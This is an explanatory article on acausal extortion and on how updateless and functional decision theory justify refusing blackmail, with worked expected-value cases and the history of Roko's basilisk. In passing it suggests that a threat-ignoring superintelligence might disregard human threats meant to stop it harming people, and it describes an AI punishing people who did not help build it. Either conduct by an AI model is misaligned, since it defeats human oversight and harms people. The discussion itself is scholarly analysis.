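# Refusing acausal extortion in updateless and functional decision theory

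## What are acausal extortion, updateless decision theory and functional decision theory?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are theories of rational choice designed for agents whose choices others can predict. Their defenders claim that an agent following either theory would refuse to give in to extortion, and that extortioners who foresaw this would have no reason to threaten the agent. Acausal extortion is the extreme case, in which the extortioner and the target never interact and each influences the other only by predicting or modelling it.

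### From ordinary blackmail to acausal extortion

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, describes a case in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Because pressing the button would lose her money, Alice, the extortioner, profits only if Bob, the target, believes that she will press it and pays to prevent that.

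Now suppose that Alice can predict whether Bob would pay. She makes the threat only if she expects him to pay. Once threatened, Bob faces the same payoffs as before, but whether he is threatened now depends on what Alice expects him to do. A *predictor* is anyone or anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that the same puzzles arise even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time.

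Now suppose Bob is a computer program and Alice has a copy of his code. She can run the copy, give it a fake threat and see whether it pays. Bob's reasoning then happens in two places, and both copies reach the same answer if they get the same inputs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar blackmailer, an AI researcher who has the source code of a rich stock-trading program. In a harder version, the researcher has only the program's original code, and the program has had a chance to rewrite itself since.

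In the last case, Alice and Bob live so far apart that no signal ever passes between them. She cannot send him a demand, and her button does not affect his money, but she can still work out what he would do. If Bob is clever enough, he can work out that somebody like Alice exists, what she wants from him, and that she will harm something he cares about in her own part of the universe if she predicts that he will not comply. If he complies because of that reasoning, she has extorted him without any causal contact.

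*Acausal extortion* is like acausal trade, but with a threatened harm in place of a benefit. The forum question *Is acausal extortion possible?* discusses the two together. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* defines acausal trade as a speculative form of cooperation between agents that cannot affect or communicate with each other, but predict each other well enough to act for each other's benefit. Neither trade nor extortion strictly requires an agent to run a copy of the other. According to *Acausal normalcy*, agents could instead write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which takes far less computation than nested simulations.

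The best-known story of this type is Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Much of this theory began on the forum LessWrong. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post there, reports that about once a month the moderators meet a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or something similar.

### Newcomb's problem

Should Bob count the effect of being predictable when he decides whether to pay? Decision theorists usually approach that question through a puzzle that doesn't involve extortion. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) recounts that the physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. The version here follows *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

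An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or take only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and she put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now changes the contents of box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so it usually leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

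*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value, given what the act is evidence for. An agent that learns it has taken only box B can be 99% confident that the box is full, so the expected value of that act is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it learns it has taken both boxes, it can be 99% confident that box B is empty, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes only box B and nearly always gets $1,000,000.

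The money does not persuade causal theorists. As Yudkowsky reports their view, the predictor has simply decided to pay people for being irrational, as she might pay them for believing that the sky is green. Causal theorists also have a counterexample to EDT, in which a hidden lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though giving up would not protect anyone. Defenders of EDT have replies, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who side against EDT, think the example so confused that philosophers should drop it. The example still shows the kind of rule Yudkowsky and Soares wanted, one that takes the predictor into account and ignores the lesion.

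### Functional decision theory

Their rule relies on a relation they call *subjunctive dependence*. Two things subjunctively depend on the same computation when both would differ if its output were different. For example, suppose two working calculators compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but one couldn't correctly show a different answer while the other stayed the same, because the same sum determines both. Mere correlation is weaker. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green doesn't change the color of the other.

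A good predictor's forecast is related to the agent's choice in the same way that the two calculators are related to each other, because she reached it by working through a model of how the agent decides. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the rule of choosing the best output for one's decision procedure, counting every place where something runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent therefore compares a world in which its procedure outputs "box B alone" with one in which it outputs "both", given that the predictor has probably foreseen the output in each case. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, as they were for EDT, so the agent takes only box B. The same agent smokes in the lesion problem, because a lesion contains no model of how the agent decides. No signal travels backwards in time in either problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that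 the agent need not believe in one.

The agent's procedure gives one particular output, so asking what would be the case if it gave another is like asking what would be the case if 6288 + 1048 came to 3159. A statement about what would follow if a fixed computation gave an output that it does not give is a *logical counterfactual*. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such statements exists and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares adds that imagining impossibilities is not peculiar to FDT, since any deterministic agent that weighs several actions will take only one of them.

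### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

FDT and EDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree when box B is transparent too. In this variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B. Taking both boxes now yields $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than taking box B alone. A CDT agent takes both, and so does an EDT agent, because once it sees the money, its choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains. The predictor foresees this, so both agents nearly always find box B empty.

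They lack a way of choosing a *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Here the agent might see box B full or empty, and it has two actions, so there are four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the four policies have the following values before the agent looks.

| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
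| take box B alone | take both | $990,010 |
| take box B alone | take box B alone | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take box B alone | $10,010 |

The top row comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000, for the times when the predictor is right, plus 0.01 × $1,000, for the times when she wrongly leaves box B empty. An agent that chooses acts waits until it has seen the boxes, then asks which act pays more. An agent that chooses policies picks the one in the top row and follows it, so it leaves box A behind even when it sees that box B is full and knows it could take the extra $1,000.

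Many philosophers find that absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice here because the agent is then certain to get $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers them a lift if they will pay her $1,000 in the city. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the person would see nothing more to gain by paying once they were safely in the city, they cannot honestly promise to pay, so she leaves them in the desert. Many people think that a rescued passenger should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver and leaving box A behind are the same decision.

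Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that looks best before taking its observations into account, then follows it. McAllister (2011) describes this as a procedure in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent lists every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, computes the expected utility of each, and keeps the best. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the output without further calculation. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent skips the step in which a CDT or EDT agent updates its beliefs on its observations before asking which act is best. A UDT agent uses its observations only to look up what to do in the policy it has already chosen.

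### Where the theories came from

The programmer Wei Dai posted the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). Dai wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky had been discussing his own theory without publishing it. The post imagines an AI that knows its own source code. The AI asks what would follow if its code returned one output rather than another, in every program that contains that code or something logically equivalent to it.

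That version still picked an output for each input separately, and Dai soon found a fault in it. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the fault with a coin toss. Somebody shows the agent the result and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that decides each case separately can end up taking the $10 because it is unsure what it would do in the other case. Dai fixed this in UDT 1.1, which chooses a single policy for all inputs and so takes the $20.

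Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory in 2010, and he and Nate Soares presented its successor, FDT, in 2017. They credit several earlier writers with similar ideas, including the philosophers David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. UDT and FDT differ in how they handle logical counterfactuals. Dai's approach is closer to EDT and treats the agent's output as evidence, while FDT adapts the diagrams of cause and effect that causal theorists use. Under both theories, the agent considers the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure matters, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred form of FDT also chooses among policies. *Logical decision theory* (LDT) is an umbrella name for UDT, FDT and their relatives.

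### The claim about extortion

In the case where Alice forecasts Bob's answer before she speaks, she does not threaten him if she knows his policy is to refuse, because carrying out the threat would cost her $500 and bring in nothing. Soares and Fallenstein draw the same conclusion about their own blackmailer, who never attacks a program that would refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to extortion among the advantages of FDT. The general claim is that nobody has a reason to threaten an agent known to refuse. The refusal has to be a policy that the agent follows even when somebody has made the threat and will carry it out.

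The example of Alice and Bob makes refusing extortion look easier than it is. It leaves open how much refusal is worth when the predictor is sometimes wrong, and whether the reasoning applies to extortioners whom the target can only imagine. Threats also need a definition that separates them from other conditional proposals, since a shopkeeper who keeps the goods until the customer pays is setting a condition too. Alice may also choose policies herself, and commit to pressing the button whatever Bob's policy is. If Bob refuses and she presses it anyway, he has to explain why losing $10,000 was rational. Because logical counterfactuals are still poorly understood, it is unclear whether anyone has proved, or could prove, the claim that these theories recommend refusal. Finally, if a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, did ignore threats,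 it might ignore the ones that people make to stop it from harming them.

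## Why would an agent that chooses whole policies refuse to pay a blackmailer?

An agent that chooses whole policies refuses because its policy affects how often it is threatened. If an extortioner predicts well and makes threats only when she expects payment, an agent that pays will be threatened every time, while one that refuses will almost never be threatened. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail, adapted from Soares and Fallenstein.

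An extortioner has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only the target can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends the target a letter explaining this. The extortioner wants the $1,000 but does not want to incriminate herself. She predicts the target perfectly, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter. If the letter arrives, should the target pay?

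If Bob refused to pay Alice, she would still have to decide whether to spend $500 on hurting him, and he could hope that she wouldn't. The extortioner in Mechanical Blackmail has no decision left to make, because the program will publish if the target doesn't pay.

### Why CDT and EDT agents pay

A CDT agent holding the letter reasons that the extortioner has already started the program and that nothing the agent does now can change that. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the agent pays. An EDT agent pays too. It already knows that the letter has arrived, so refusing would not be evidence that the letter never came, only that the information is about to appear online.

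The extortioner can follow this reasoning too, so she predicts that the agents will pay, starts the program and collects $1,000 from each of them.

Both agents would have done better as refusers, and both can see this in advance. Suppose that before the extortioner makes her prediction, someone offers the CDT agent a contract that binds it to refuse. Signing would cause her to predict a refusal and leave the agent alone, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 for the contract. If the same offer comes after the letter, the agent turns it down, because refusing would now leave it $999,000 worse off than paying. Yudkowsky and Soares think this change of mind counts against CDT. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to refuse, it should also be rational to refuse predictably without a contract, which takes foresight to arrange and may cost money.

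### What an FDT agent compares

Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories as formulas that differ only in how the agent imagines taking an action:

- EDT: argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome. E(V | …) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar, and argmaxₐ gives the action a that makes this expected value largest. OBS is what the agent has observed, here the letter, and ACT is what the agent does. P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a graph of which things depend on which. The operator do(…) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable in the graph to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on that variable, and leaves the rest unchanged.

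The EDT formula has no such operator, so an EDT agent revises all its beliefs as if it had learned that it will do a. A CDT agent sets ACT, and an FDT agent sets FDT(P, G, x), the output of its own decision procedure. Both the FDT agent's act and any accurate prediction of that act depend on this output. Levinstein and Soares (2020) summarize the approach in *Cheating Death in Damascus*: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The FDT formula refers to itself, but this is not a problem because an agent can name the output of its procedure before it knows what the output is.

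The formulas also treat the letter differently. The EDT and CDT formulas include OBS = x, so an EDT or CDT agent considers only scenarios in which the letter has arrived. In the FDT formula, x appears only in the name of a variable, which stands for what the procedure returns when it receives a letter. The FDT agent can therefore allow that it might have observed something else if its output were different.

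In Mechanical Blackmail, the agent therefore imagines two scenarios:

- It sets its output to "pay". The extortioner predicts payment and starts the program, the letter arrives, and the agent wires her $1,000.
- It sets its output to "refuse". The extortioner predicts a refusal and never starts the program, so the agent loses nothing.

The agent refuses because losing nothing is better than losing $1,000. It can draw this graph without a general theory of logical counterfactuals because the description of the extortioner specifies what depends on what.

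The formula as printed picks an action for a single observation, whereas a UDT agent picks a whole policy. The difference doesn't matter here because the target has nothing to decide unless a letter comes. The only two policies to compare are paying if a letter comes and refusing if one does. As before, the first costs $1,000 and the second costs $0.

Soares and Fallenstein suggest thinking of the agent as unable to tell whether it is really facing the threat or is only part of the extortioner's prediction. On this view, refusing does not mean ignoring the letter, though it may look that way. To predict the agent's response, the extortioner has to work out what it would do if the letter came. If she never errs, an agent that would refuse never receives a real letter, and its answer to one matters only because she has worked it out in advance.

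An FDT agent also would not want to become a CDT agent temporarily, pay, and then change back. It would reason that a procedure that arranges to do this is still a procedure that pays, and that the extortioner would have foreseen this too.

### When the extortioner makes mistakes

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, refusing costs the target nothing. Suppose instead that she mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. A target that pays still receives a letter every time and loses $1,000, while a target that refuses receives a letter with probability e and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of e × $1,000,000.

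Yudkowsky and Soares set e at 0.0009. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is $100 less than paying, so an FDT agent refuses. Out of 10,000 refusers, nine lose $1,000,000 each and the rest lose nothing. Those nine refuse with the letter in front of them, knowing that the extortioner has made a mistake and that the program will publish. Schwarz notes that decision theorists have usually considered refusing in such a position irrational. Risk aversion does not change the calculation, because Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to measure how much the agent values each outcome.

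The two policies cost the same when the extortioner's error rate, e, satisfies e × $1,000,000 = $1,000, which gives e = 0.1%. Above that rate, an FDT agent pays. The agent refuses only when refusing costs less on average, since FDT has no rule against paying extortioners.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.011% to illustrate the case where the agent pays. This must be a slip, because at that rate refusing has an expected cost of 0.00011 × $1,000,000 = $110, much less than the $1,000 demanded, so the agent should refuse. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average and paying is $100 cheaper.

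They also assume that the extortioner never overlooks a payer, but this hardly affects the result. If she overlooks payers as often as she wrongly threatens refusers, paying costs slightly less than $1,000 on average, and the threshold falls from 0.1% to about 0.0999%.

### A general rule for refusing

The same comparison works for any demand and any harm. Let D be the demand and H the harm to the target if it refuses. Let p be the chance that the extortioner threatens the target if its policy is to pay, and r the chance that she threatens it if its policy is to refuse. Paying costs p × D on average and refusing costs r × H, so the target should refuse if

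r × H < p × D.

Dividing both sides by p × H gives r/p < D/H. The left side is the rate at which refusers receive threats divided by the rate for payers, and the right side is the demand divided by the harm. Refusing is therefore easiest to justify when the extortioner threatens payers much more often than refusers, or when she demands nearly as much as she threatens to destroy.

The table applies the rule to Alice and Bob, to Mechanical Blackmail, and to the stock-trading program that Soares and Fallenstein describe. In that last case, an AI researcher threatens a loss of at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The table assumes that payers always receive a threat, so p = 1.

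| Case | Demand | Harm to the target | Refusing is cheaper if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| The stock-trading program | $100 million | $150 million | about 67% |

How accurate a predictor must be for refusing to be the better policy thus depends heavily on the stakes. Suppose a predictor is right about both payers and refusers 90% of the time, so that p = 90% and r = 10%. The stock-trading program should refuse, because refusing costs $15 million on average and paying costs $90 million. The target in Mechanical Blackmail should pay, because refusing costs $100,000 on average and paying costs $900. Bob should also pay, but only by a small margin, because refusing costs him $1,000 on average and paying costs him $900.

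The rule assumes that the harm always follows a refusal and never follows a payment. If the extortioner carries out only a fraction c of her threats, the expected loss from refusing falls to r × c × H, which makes refusing easier to justify. If she sometimes takes the money and does the harm anyway, the expected loss from paying rises. A target known to pay may also attract repeated threats, in which case p and r should be the number of threats it can expect rather than the chance of a single one. Suppose a payer can expect 20 demands of $1,000 over its lifetime, and a refuser can expect 0.01 threats, each carrying a harm of $1,000,000. The expected loss is $20,000 from paying and $10,000 from refusing, so the target should refuse, even though a 1% chance of a threat would be ten times too high to justify refusing in a single encounter.

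So far the demand has been fixed, but a real extortioner can choose how much to ask for. If payers always receive a threat, the target prefers to pay any demand smaller than r × H. With a harm of $1,000,000, an extortioner who wrongly threatens 1% of refusers can therefore get just under $10,000, while one who never makes a mistake gets nothing. Greater accuracy reduces the amount she can get, at least from targets who know how accurate she is and choose their policies accordingly. An unresponsive extortioner threatens payers and refusers alike, so r = p and the rule recommends refusing only if she demands more than H.

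### Why would an extortioner avoid threatening refusers?

The extortioner in Mechanical Blackmail gains $1,000 if a target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so sending a letter is worthwhile only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. The researcher who threatens the stock-trading program stands to gain $100 million or lose $150 million. He would need to be only 60% sure if he were risk-neutral, but Soares and Fallenstein describe him as very risk-averse.

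*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* presents a more familiar version, in which a criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, he has wasted a hack and attracted police attention, so he first predicts the company's answer and doesn't attack if it would refuse. The post compares this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects a lopsided offer loses money that time, but proposers learn to make fairer offers because responders reject lopsided ones. On this view, a predictor who acts on what the target would do is another player responding to the target's strategy.

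The extortioner's losses protect refusers only if enough of her targets would refuse. Suppose she faces 100 possible targets in Mechanical Blackmail, 50 of whom would pay. Threatening all the payers brings in $50,000, and wrongly threatening a fraction e of the 50 refusers costs her e × $50 million. She profits only if e is below 0.1%, which is also the error rate below which refusing is the better policy. If 99 of the 100 would pay, she collects $99,000 and her mistakes about the one refuser cost her e × $1,000,000, so she profits at any error rate below 9.9%. If she errs 5% of the time, the lone refuser loses $50,000 on average and would do better to pay $1,000.

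That calculation holds the other 99 fixed. Under FDT, they should not be held fixed if they all reason in the same way as the lone refuser, since they will all reach the same conclusion. If all 100 would refuse, the extortioner loses money on every threat however well she predicts, and if she knows this, she has no reason to threaten any of them. An FDT agent thus has a stronger case for refusing when the agents around it are similar than when they would pay regardless of what it does.

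### An extortioner who read the original code

A CDT agent would pay for a contract that bound it to refuse, and if it can rewrite its own code, it can bind itself without one. Soares and Fallenstein use two versions of the stock-trading case to show why leaving the agent to fix itself is not enough.

In the version called Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher obtains the program's source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the program at least $150 million each. After he releases it, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment will stop it. He releases it only if he is quite sure the program will pay. A CDT program that finds the virus already released pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million.

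Choosing whole policies is enough to solve this problem. Even a program that counts only causal effects will prefer a policy of refusing if it evaluates policies from a point before the researcher steals its code, because its code will cause his prediction. It will then refuse if the virus appears. An ordinary CDT program would reach the same result by rewriting itself, as long as it thought of doing so before the theft.

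Soares and Fallenstein call the harder version Retro Blackmail, in which the events happen in this order:

1. The researcher obtains the program's original code.
2. The program, which knows this, has a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher predicts from the original code whether the program will rewrite itself and whether it will pay.
4. He releases the virus if he is confident that it will pay.

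The program should use its chance to become one that refuses to pay. The researcher could then predict this from the original code, and he would not release the virus.

A CDT program nevertheless leaves itself unchanged. The researcher is studying an old copy of the code, and nothing the program does now can causally affect what that copy would do. If the copy would turn itself into a refuser, the researcher will not release the virus, and the program is safe whether or not it rewrites itself. If the copy would not, he will release the virus, and the program would rather be able to pay. Becoming a refuser therefore gains the program nothing and may cost it $50 million. The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same form. The researcher can tell from the original code that the program will reason this way, so he releases the virus and collects his $100 million.

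The CDT program might even pay to stop someone from installing a patch that would improve it by making it refuse. If it is certain that the old copy would avoid the patch, it expects the virus to come either way, and expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it could be willing to pay $49 million to keep the patch out.

Whenever a CDT agent chooses its own successor, it will choose one that takes account of predictions people make by studying the agent from that moment on, since its choice causes those predictions. The successor will not take account of predictions based on earlier copies, so anyone with an old copy of the code can keep extorting it, however many times it rewrites itself.

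Choosing among whole policies does not solve this problem if the agent still evaluates them by their causal effects. Adopting a policy of refusal now does not cause the old copy to have had one, so a version of CDT that chooses policies still pays in Retro Blackmail. The agent also has to recognize subjunctive dependence. The old copy would face the same question about rewriting itself and reason about it the same way, so it would reach the same conclusion as the program. If they conclude that they should become refusers, the researcher foresees this and the program loses nothing, whereas it loses $100 million if they conclude that they should not. UDT and FDT agents make that comparison and refuse, without needing to rewrite themselves.

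### Paying for good news

In the cases so far, CDT and EDT agents both pay because they take the threat as given. EDT agents will also pay someone who threatens no harm at all. In XOR Blackmail, as Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how the homeowner would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter, which explains all this, in exactly two situations:

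- The house has no termites, and the homeowner would pay.
- The house has termites, and the homeowner would not pay.

"XOR" means "one or the other but not both". Suppose the letter arrives and the homeowner follows EDT. She reasons that if she pays, the letter must have come because the house is free of termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it must have come because the house has termites, and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. Yet the predictor hasn't threatened to do anything to her house, and paying doesn't remove termites, so her $1,000 buys only the news that the house has none.

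Comparing the two policies before any letter arrives shows that paying wastes money. Let t be the probability that the house has termites. A homeowner who refuses loses $1,000,000 if there are termites and nothing otherwise, so her average loss is t × $1,000,000. A homeowner who pays also loses $1,000,000 if there are termites, in which case no letter comes. If there are none, the letter comes and she loses $1,000. Her average loss is t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000. If t is 1%, the average loss is $10,000 for refusing and $10,990 for paying.

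A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a slightly higher cost for paying, because its formula includes the $1,000 payment even when the house has termites. With t at 1%, that makes the cost $11,000. But under the rules of the story, a payer with termites never receives a letter, so never pays. Paying is still worse after this correction for any t below 100%.

The loss is much larger in the original version of the problem, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail. Their stock-trading program believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. A program that refuses loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average. A program that pays loses the same $0.6 million from scandals and another 0.996 × $100 million = $99.6 million to the researcher, for a total of $100.2 million. An EDT program would pay the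 $100 million 99.6% of the time, even though paying does nothing to reduce the $0.6 million expected loss from scandals.

A standard defense of EDT against charges of this kind is the tickle defense, developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent that notices its own craving for cigarettes already has evidence that it has the lesion. Smoking gives it no further evidence, so it may as well smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defense fails in XOR Blackmail. Even an EDT homeowner who knows her own motives perfectly pays, because the predictor's rule for sending letters guarantees the link between paying and having no termites. They say the only way to stop an EDT agent from paying is to make it so certain that it will refuse that it cannot consider paying.

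CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the letter and does have termites. The CDT agent believes that if it had paid, it would still have received the letter and would still have had termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent believes that it would still have had termites but would not have received the letter. The CDT agent holds the prediction fixed when it imagines acting differently. This leads it to refuse in XOR Blackmail, where the prediction affects only the letter, but to pay in Mechanical Blackmail, where the prediction determines whether the agent is in danger.

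A UDT agent refuses in both cases, even if it treats its choices as evidence, as EDT does. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about whether the agent has termites, but it means losing $1,000 whenever there are none. The correlation that misleads an EDT agent appears only after the agent updates on the letter, and a UDT agent chooses its policy before updating.

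## Does the argument hold for extortioners the agent never meets?

The argument for refusing mostly gets stronger when the agent never meets the extortioner. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target whose policy is to pay loses nothing unless a letter arrives. When there is no letter, the target has to give in to an extortioner who may not exist. However, an extortioner who follows UDT or FDT can also have reason to carry out a punishment that no longer benefits her, so the target can't assume that distant threats won't be carried out.

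### Extortion without a letter

Suppose again that Alice and Bob live so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Bob can still do something in his own part of the universe that is worth $1,000 to Alice, and Alice can still pay $500 to destroy something he cares about in hers. For her to extort him, three conditions have to hold:

- Alice predicts Bob's policy. She never sees what he does, so her punishment can depend only on her prediction.
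- Bob models Alice well enough to know what she wants and that she would punish him for not doing it.
- Alice carries out the punishment if she predicts that Bob won't comply, even though this costs her money and can't change what he does.

Agents who influence each other this way may have no direct evidence that the other exists, as LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* notes. Bob therefore has to allow for the possibility that there is no Alice. With D as the cost of complying and H as the harm, as before, let r be the chance that a distant agent harms him if his policy is to refuse, and q the chance that one harms him if it is to comply. Refusing costs r × H on average and complying costs D + q × H, so he should refuse if

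r − q < D/H.

If complying costs $1,000 and the harm is $1,000,000, Bob should refuse unless complying lowers the chance of harm by more than 0.1 percentage points. Suppose he thinks that complying would make him safe, and that there is one chance in 10,000 that Alice exists and would punish him for refusing. Refusing then costs $100 on average, while complying costs $1,000 whether or not she exists.

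The missing letter also changes what it means for an extortioner to respond to her target. In Mechanical Blackmail, the extortioner could choose not to send a letter to someone who would refuse. Alice never sends anything, so she can only choose a policy about whom to punish. If she is a responsive extortioner, she leaves out anyone who would refuse regardless of her policy, because punishing them would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If she also predicts perfectly, everyone her policy covers complies, so she never punishes anybody.

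### Why would she carry out the punishment?

Suppose Alice follows CDT and has worked out that Bob won't comply. Pressing the button would cost her $500 and couldn't change his mind, so she doesn't press it. LessWrong's encyclopedia page *Roko's basilisk* applies this reasoning to a target that can read its extortioner's source code. The target can see that a CDT extortioner would not waste resources on punishing a decision already made, so it has no reason to fear punishment.

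A UDT extortioner asks which policy is best before she knows what any particular target will do. Suppose she has many possible targets and can't tell in advance which of them would give in. If she punishes everyone who refuses, a fraction k of them comply, each giving her $1,000, and punishing each of the others costs her $500. Her average gain per target is

k × $1,000 − (1 − k) × $500,

which is positive if k is more than one third. If half of them comply, she gains $250 per target. If she had no policy of punishing, she would gain nothing. When she comes to a target that has refused, she presses the button and loses $500, for the same reason that an FDT agent refuses to pay with the letter in front of it. In each case the agent follows a policy that looked best in advance, against its interest at the time.

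An agent that can keep a promise after it has stopped being useful can also carry out a threat at a loss, according to LessWrong. Bob therefore can't dismiss Alice's threat just because punishing him would be pointless. A better answer is that k depends on what agents like him do. If only 20% of Alice's targets comply, punishing the rest makes her lose $200 per target on average, so she would do better to drop the policy. This answer assumes that she hasn't bound herself to punish refusers however much she loses.

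### Roko's basilisk

The extortioner in Roko's basilisk would exist in the target's future. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko published a post about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. Roko suggested that a superintelligence of this kind might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected the punishment would give more, which would make a good outcome more likely. The AI would have most reason to target people who had thought about the argument, because they were best placed to model the AI.

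Roko meant this as an objection to the proposal and concluded that nobody should build such an AI. LessWrong reports that RationalWiki editors later misread the post as promoting Yudkowsky's program.

The future AI could look up who had given money, so it would not have to predict anyone. The target would still need to model the AI, and the AI would still need a reason to punish people for a past it couldn't change. In the simplified version of the story on LessWrong, the target is certain that the AI will exist, so complying can bring it about sooner or leave it richer, but can't affect whether it exists. If the target is not certain, refusing has an extra advantage, because an AI that depends on people giving in may never exist if they refuse.

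Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment. He wrote that people give a distant superintelligence a motive to extort them only by thinking about it in enough detail. He added that there was an obvious equilibrium in which an agent accepts every beneficial acausal trade and ignores every attempt at acausal extortion, though he admitted that nobody had proved this formally. He then deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for several years.

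The ban drew attention to the story and led many outsiders to think that LessWrong's users believed it. In 2014, Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had been foolish to shout at Roko and had never thought the argument was right. He had worried that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no benefit to readers that justified the risk.

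According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong users did not generally accept Roko's argument. A LessWrong page quotes the writer Gwern as saying that only a few of them seemed to take it very seriously, and describes the basilisk as never having been dangerous. These accounts come from within the community that outsiders were criticizing, and even according to the page, the ban made good information hard to collect. In religious studies, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats the story as a case of implicit religion, in which people's commitments take a religious form.

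### How much does the target have to know?

In 2014, Yudkowsky explained on Reddit why he thought the basilisk doesn't work. He began with the objection that punishing people afterwards gains the AI nothing, but he did not rely on it, because his own decision theory gives agents reasons to take actions with no causal benefit. He put more weight on how little humans know about the AI.

Yudkowsky's argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. Under his theory, two agents can cooperate in a single round if each knows enough about how the other reasons to be sure that it won't cheat. An extortioner cheats by letting the target believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out. The extortioner has a reason to punish only if the target can tell whether the threat is a bluff.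 In the reply that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky says that nobody on Earth, including himself, knows enough to be extorted this way even if they tried.

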